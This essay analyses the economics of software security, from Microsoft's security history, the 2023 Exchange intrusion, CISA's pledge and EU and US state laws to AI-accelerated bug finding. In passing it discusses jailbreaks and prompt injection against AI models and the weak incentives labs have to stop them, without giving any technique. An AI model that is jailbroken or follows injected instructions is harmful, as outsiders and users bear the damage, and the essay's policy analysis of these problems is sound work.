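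Delaying a release was expensive for software vendors because the first product to get ahead may take most of the market. People want the program that others already use, developers write add-ons for the most popular system, and switching later is a nuisance. Anderson calls "ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3" perfectly rational in such a market. Strict security could also reduce a vendor's sales, since it made work harder for the outside developers whose programs made the system worth buying.

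Customers could change this by paying more for secure products, but most of them can't tell which products are secure. Anderson borrows an example from the economist George Akerlof. A town has 100 good used cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones, or "lemons", worth $1,000 each. Only the sellers know which is which. Buyers who assume even odds will pay $2,000, but nobody sells a good car at that price. Buyers soon notice that they are getting only lemons, and the price drops to $1,000. Similarly, a vendor who spends heavily on security struggles to charge more for it, because most buyers can't tell that the product is more secure.

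Independent testing could help, depending on who pays for it. Under an early US scheme called the Orange Book, the government tested products that it planned to rely on. Under its successor, the Common Criteria, vendors pay a commercial laboratory, so they have a reason to look for the most lenient one. The Common Criteria hadn't worked satisfactorily in any of the about half a dozen disputed cases Anderson had been involved in.

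The US government has also tried to give shoppers a label, the Cyber Trust Mark, for devices that meet security standards. Officials were still working through the testing requirements in October, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *FCC commissioner hopes Cyber Trust Mark products reach shoppers within a year*.

Better tools don't remove the problem of weak incentives. In 2007 Ross Anderson and Tyler Moore wrote that programmers had better tools and training than ten years earlier but still had little incentive to use them for security, according to TaoSecurity's *Excerpts from Ross Anderson / Tyler Moore Paper* (2007).

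### What changed Microsoft's calculation

Microsoft's own costs rose sharply in 2001, when someone found a major flaw in Windows XP within months of its release. Route Fifty's *When software development produces a lemon, make lemonade* quotes Matt Thomlinson, a Microsoft security executive, who remembered so many customers calling that the local telephone network struggled to keep up. Microsoft bused engineers to the call center to help people clean up their computers, which delayed the next version of Windows because many of those engineers were supposed to be working on it. All of this raised *s* in the inequality.

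Customers could also switch to a competitor, at least for web servers. In September 2001, the research firm Gartner advised companies hit by both the Code Red worm and that month's Nimda worm to immediately start looking for alternatives to IIS, Microsoft's web server. The threat to Microsoft was credible because Apache, a rival web server, was free and already popular. Replacing Windows on desktop computers would have been much harder.

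Gates sent his memo the following January, and the Slammer worm kept up the pressure a year later. The timing supports a commercial explanation, but it doesn't show how much of the change was due to the worms, to unhappy customers, or to what Gates himself had come to believe.

Large customers later helped keep the new practices in place. Governments began to require the SDL process in procurement, according to Route Fifty, and the US National Security Agency concluded that the process had helped make Windows 7 more secure. Such an agency can examine a product in ways an ordinary buyer can't, so it is less likely to buy an insecure one unknowingly.

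### The 2023 intrusion

The pressure on Microsoft did not last. In its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), the US government's Cyber Safety Review Board described how hackers linked to the Chinese government had read the mail of 22 organizations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary and the ambassador to China. The hackers downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

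The attackers had obtained a signing key, which Microsoft's systems use to certify that a login is genuine. Microsoft created the key in 2016 and had planned to retire it in March 2021. It should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a separate flaw let it open government and business accounts too.

Microsoft replaced old keys by hand until 2021, when it stopped after a large cloud outage. It had not finished the automatic system that would have taken over, and it had no alarm for keys that had been in use too long. Other large cloud companies had protections that Microsoft lacked.

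Anderson's argument would predict this, because customers notice an outage within minutes and complain, but they cannot see that a key is seven years old.

The State Department discovered the intrusion before Microsoft did. It could do so because its premium license included a log of who had opened which messages. Customers with cheaper licenses didn't get that log. Anderson had described this kind of pricing in 2001, quoting a French economist who said railway companies left third-class carriages without roofs to frighten passengers who could afford second class into paying for it. The Board recommended that cloud companies include basic security logs at no extra charge.

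The Board also criticized what Microsoft told the public. In September 2023 Microsoft published a probable explanation of how the hackers had obtained the key. It soon realized that it had no evidence for a central part of the explanation, but didn't correct it until March 2024, after the Board had asked repeatedly. When the Board finished its review, Microsoft still didn't know how the hackers had obtained the key.

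The Board called Microsoft's security culture "inadequate" and concluded that the company had drifted from the principles in the Gates memo. It suggested that Microsoft consider delaying new features until security had improved substantially, which is close to what Gates had told employees 22 years earlier.

These findings are strong evidence, since the Board interviewed 20 organizations and Microsoft cooperated fully. But they don't show that the SDL had stopped working on the products it covered, because much of what went wrong was in how Microsoft ran its cloud service, such as leaving an old key in use. AI labs also run hosted services, so they can make the same mistakes even if they train their models carefully.

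### The Secure Future Initiative

Microsoft announced its response, the Secure Future Initiative, in November 2023, before the Board had reported. By April 2025 the company had put in the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working full time for 11 months, according to Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025). That is about 22 times the work 8,500 people could have done in the two-month halt of 2002.

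Microsoft calls its Secure Future Initiative (SFI) the largest cybersecurity engineering project in history. Thurrott's *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report* rejects that claim because the company didn't stop developing its main products, as it had during an earlier security effort. Microsoft is probably right about the amount of work. But the earlier halt was better evidence that security came first, because it delayed products the company wanted to sell.

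The results look good, though they are limited. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) reports that phishing-resistant logins now protect 99.97% of user-device combinations at the company. Microsoft has also removed 1.4 million unused applications and cut off public access to more than 732,000 resources.

Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) counts three objectives as complete, three as nearly complete and twelve as having made significant progress. The Secure Future Initiative (SFI) had 28 objectives in April 2025, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Announces Host of Security Advancements* (2025). If that number hasn't changed, these counts leave out ten of them.

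All of these figures come from Microsoft, and they count protective measures rather than break-ins. Removing 1.4 million unused applications surely gives attackers fewer ways in, but the number doesn't measure how much harder attacks have become.

### A pledge that nobody enforces

In April 2023, CISA began its Secure by Design campaign to persuade vendors to take on more of the security burden. Cybersecurity Dive describes the campaign as a voluntary alternative to regulation. The campaign's main output was a pledge for makers of business software.

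CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge* has seven goals:

- get more customers to use a second login step, such as a code or a security key
- reduce default passwords
- reduce whole classes of vulnerability
- get more customers to install patches
- publish a policy for people who report flaws
- publish accurate and timely CVE records
- give customers the logs they need to detect an intrusion.

Companies promise to make a good-faith effort for a year and to publish any measurable progress. The pledge isn't legally binding, and CISA neither enforces it nor checks whether companies keep it.

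Some companies that signed the pledge made progress on its goals. The Record reports that Okta, which makes login systems, had completed three of the seven goals and considered itself on track for the rest. Microsoft had finished giving customers more log data, which the State Department had previously had to pay extra for. A leader of the effort at CISA told The Record that the pledge had "exceeded expectations".

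It is unclear how much of this the pledge caused. Microsoft had been under pressure from Congress over its logs, and companies that were already improving had the most reason to sign. The best idea in the pledge may be its suggestion that vendors publish how many customers have installed each patch. Buyers could use these figures to compare products, which would partly reduce the lemons problem.

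CISA's Secure by Design pledge started with 68 signers and soon had more than 250. In June 2026 it had 367, according to Bright Defense's *CISA Pledge Adds Vendor Review Signal* (2026). But CISA lost more than a third of its workforce in 2025 through layoffs, buyouts and early retirement, according to Axios' *How Trump 2.0 has shaped and shrunk the top U.S. cyber agency* (2026). Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek, who helped lead the Secure by Design campaign, resigned that April, and Nextgov/FCW's *CISA officials who led Secure by Design initiative resign* (2025) reported that the campaign's future was uncertain.

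Other US reforms have slipped. CSC 2.0 (2026), a project that tracks a list of recommended cybersecurity reforms, found that nearly a quarter of the reforms the government had fully implemented were no longer fully implemented.

CISA has long insisted that the campaign applies to AI. In *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*, Lai and Spring describe AI as a type of software and want its makers to follow ordinary security practice from planning to retirement. They accept that some attacks are specific to AI, but think those matter mainly once the rest of the system is secure, because until then an attacker can change a model's output by breaking into the computer it runs on.

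That is good advice for stopping intruders, but it doesn't help with jailbreaks, because a jailbreaker is a user who already has a valid account. A lab could meet all seven goals of the pledge and still have a model that anyone could jailbreak in an afternoon.

### Legal duties in Europe

In 2024 the European Union adopted the Cyber Resilience Act, which makes secure design compulsory for most software and connected devices sold there. Manufacturers must not release a product with known exploitable vulnerabilities. They must ship it with secure default settings and fix its flaws throughout a support period that normally lasts at least five years. The most serious violations can bring fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

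From September 11, 2026, the Act requires a manufacturer that learns of an attack exploiting a flaw in its product to warn the authorities within 24 hours and send more details within 72. Most of the Act's other duties apply from December 11, 2027, so it's too early to know whether they work.

Fines of this size raise the vendor's share of the losses, a part of the inequality that a voluntary pledge barely changes. The Act will probably do more about prompt injection than about jailbreaks, because a laptop assistant that leaks its owner's files looks much like any other insecure product. But the Act largely leaves out online-only services, which is how most people use the leading models.

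### Who can put pressure on an AI lab

Labs have commercial reasons to work on prompt injection because it harms their customers. A company whose email assistant leaks its files to a stranger can complain, ask for better protection in its next contract, or move to another lab's model, which is usually easier than abandoning Windows was in 2001.

Vendors would have stronger incentives to build in security if customers could compare products. A model's resistance to attack can vary greatly between settings, as Claude Opus 4.6's did, so customers need results from the same test, in the setting they care about, for every model they might buy.

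The victims of jailbreaks are mostly outsiders who have no contract with the lab. Anderson cites the economist Hal Varian's remark that people might pay $100 for software to protect their own computer but hardly $1 to stop it being used to attack Amazon. A lab's customers similarly have little reason to pay to protect others, and some don't want the safeguard at all, unlike buyers in the used-car market, who wanted good cars. Each false positive annoys a paying customer, so a lab that tightens its safeguards may lose business to a less careful rival.

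Pressure on AI labs to address jailbreaks has to come mostly from governments, courts and public opinion. Within weeks of the government order against Fable 5, Anthropic had a new classifier and an open channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks.

Reputation is a weaker force. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, has a panel of experts grade the leading developers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that in its summer 2026 index, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all got a C+ for risk assessment, while Meta got a D+ and SpaceXAI a D−. These grades may embarrass Meta and SpaceXAI, but they give customers no reason to prefer one of the three C+ companies over another.

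Incentives can't be the whole explanation, because labs in much the same market got very different results in FAR.AI's tests. Some companies evidently try much harder than their customers require. But that effort depends on managers' choices, which later managers can reverse, as happened at Microsoft.

### Three state laws

US states have begun to require some practices that AI labs had adopted voluntarily. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework, but gives them only 72 hours to report incidents, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The penalty for a first violation can reach $1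 million.

Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, is similar but adds annual independent audits from 2028. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the audit requirement as a first for a state law. The audits could be the most useful of these requirements, because an auditor can check whether the safeguards in a framework exist and work. But if labs can shop around for auditors, the lenient ones will get the business, as Anderson complained of the Common Criteria.

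California lets each lab decide how strong its safeguards should be, but can fine a lab that doesn't follow its own framework. That improves on CISA's pledge, which a company can break without penalty, but the risk of a fine also gives labs a reason to promise less. Because the law mostly defines a critical safety incident by serious harm, a lab that hears of a jailbreak nobody has yet misused probably doesn't have to report it.

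A $1 million fine is also only 0.2% of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year, so the main effect of these laws may be to make information public.

### When liability discourages record-keeping

Anderson said in TechRadar's *Security and your mother's Linux box* that car makers once had the same poor incentives as software vendors, and that fixing them took two generations and litigation. This seems to support letting victims sue AI labs, which would make the labs pay for more of the damage they cause.

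Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out a drawback of negligence liability, which is that a lab's own records of risks can be used against it. To win a negligence case, a victim generally has to show that the company knew or should have known about a danger and failed to take reasonable care. A jailbreak report with a note saying the lab had decided to fix the problem later would be strong evidence. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that developers might avoid documenting risks because "creating such a record might later help plaintiffs establish negligence".

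Labs care about liability. In April 2026 OpenAI testified in favor of SB 3444, a bill to limit developers' liability for mass harm, though it retreated after a public backlash. Anthropic opposed the bill from the start. Labs plausibly consider the risk of lawsuits when deciding how to handle jailbreak reports, but this isn't direct evidence that any lab has ignored a report for that reason.

Ignoring reports would also be a poor defense, because the sender still has a copy that a victim's lawyer could show to a court along with the automated reply.

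US banks had to prove that a disputed cash machine withdrawal was genuine, which gave them a strong reason to keep good records. A better rule for AI labs might similarly require them to prove that they handled a reported jailbreak with reasonable care, so their records would help them in court. Requiring labs to log every serious report would also work, because a lab could then be penalized for having no record.

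### When AI finds flaws faster than people can fix them

AI has made software flaws easy to find. SC Media's *New coalition aims to streamline open source bug fixes* (2026) reports that Athena, a group of two dozen companies, had processed more than 20,000 findings in open-source software and developed more than 2,000 patches by June. Some findings were probably duplicates or mistakes, and one patch can fix several flaws, but the backlog was clearly large.

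Governments and companies have mostly responded by organizing the repair work. In June the Linux Foundation (2026) and companies including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI launched Akrites, a coalition to defend open-source software, with a shared security incident response team. *White House launches 'Gold Eagle' cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Hale, 2026) describes a government scheme to share and patch the flaws that AI finds.

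CISA has stopped publishing its weekly list of new vulnerabilities and wants to help companies pick out the ones that matter (Geller, 2026, *CISA ends weekly vulnerability roundups as part of shift to prioritization approach*). It also plans to improve the quality of CVE records as their number surges. Outside experts are skeptical, partly because CISA hasn't released the figures needed to measure the improvement (Starks, 2026, *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program*).

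Whether all this finding helps attackers or defenders more depends on how much of it there is. Anderson imagines a product with a million bugs, each of which takes a billion hours of testing to find on average. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year finds about one bug. A defender who tests for 10 million hours finds thousands, but has only about a 1% chance of having found the attacker's. (Anderson gives 10%, but his own numbers imply 1%, which makes his point stronger.)

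Now suppose AI lets both sides test *x* times as much. After a year, the number of bugs that the attacker has found and the defender hasn't is roughly

*x* × e^(−*x*/100)

Without AI, *x* is 1 and the attacker has about one such bug. When *x* is 100, the attacker has about 37. When *x* is 1,000, the defender has found almost all the bugs and the attacker has practically none. So AI may make things considerably worse for defenders before it makes them much better.

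The good outcome depends on defenders fixing every bug as soon as they find it. If they fix only a tenth of the bugs they find, roughly the ratio of Athena's patches to its findings, an attacker with *x* at 1,000 has about 900 usable bugs. At that point, finding more bugs helps the defender very little.

Microsoft has had its Security Development Lifecycle (SDL) for more than 20 years, and AI is still finding thousands of flaws in its products. Since Microsoft did the most to promote secure design, this may suggest that AI labs shouldn't expect much from copying the approach.

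Lord and Zabierek draw the opposite conclusion. In November 2026 they founded a nonprofit to promote secure design. Zabierek and Lord (2026), in *Introducing the Software Safety Institute*, write that the flaws AI is finding have been in the code for years and belong to the same classes that topped the lists 20 years ago. They don't object to advising people to install updates faster, but think it can't keep pace. (They were also asking for donations, so they have an interest in the problem looking urgent.)

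They are mostly right, because much of the SDL consisted of looking for flaws one at a time, which AI now does better. The SDL did much less to stop programmers from writing memory errors, as Android's move to Rust later did. Anderson similarly suggested in 2001 that if half of a product's security bugs are of one kind, a new compiler might remove that half. In the example above, that would remove about 450 of the attacker's 900 bugs without anyone having to find them first.

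Secure design can't replace patching for the enormous amount of old code still in use. The most urgent job for that code is to write and install fixes faster. But each new program that repeats the old mistakes adds to a backlog of fixes that is already too long.

AI could eventually give vendors more reason to build in security, too. A flaw that would once have stayed hidden for ten years may now be found in a week, so vendors have more to lose by shipping it. Customers may also be able to test a product with AI before they buy it, especially when they can see the source code. A vendor whose product has fewer flaws could then prove that to customers and charge more.
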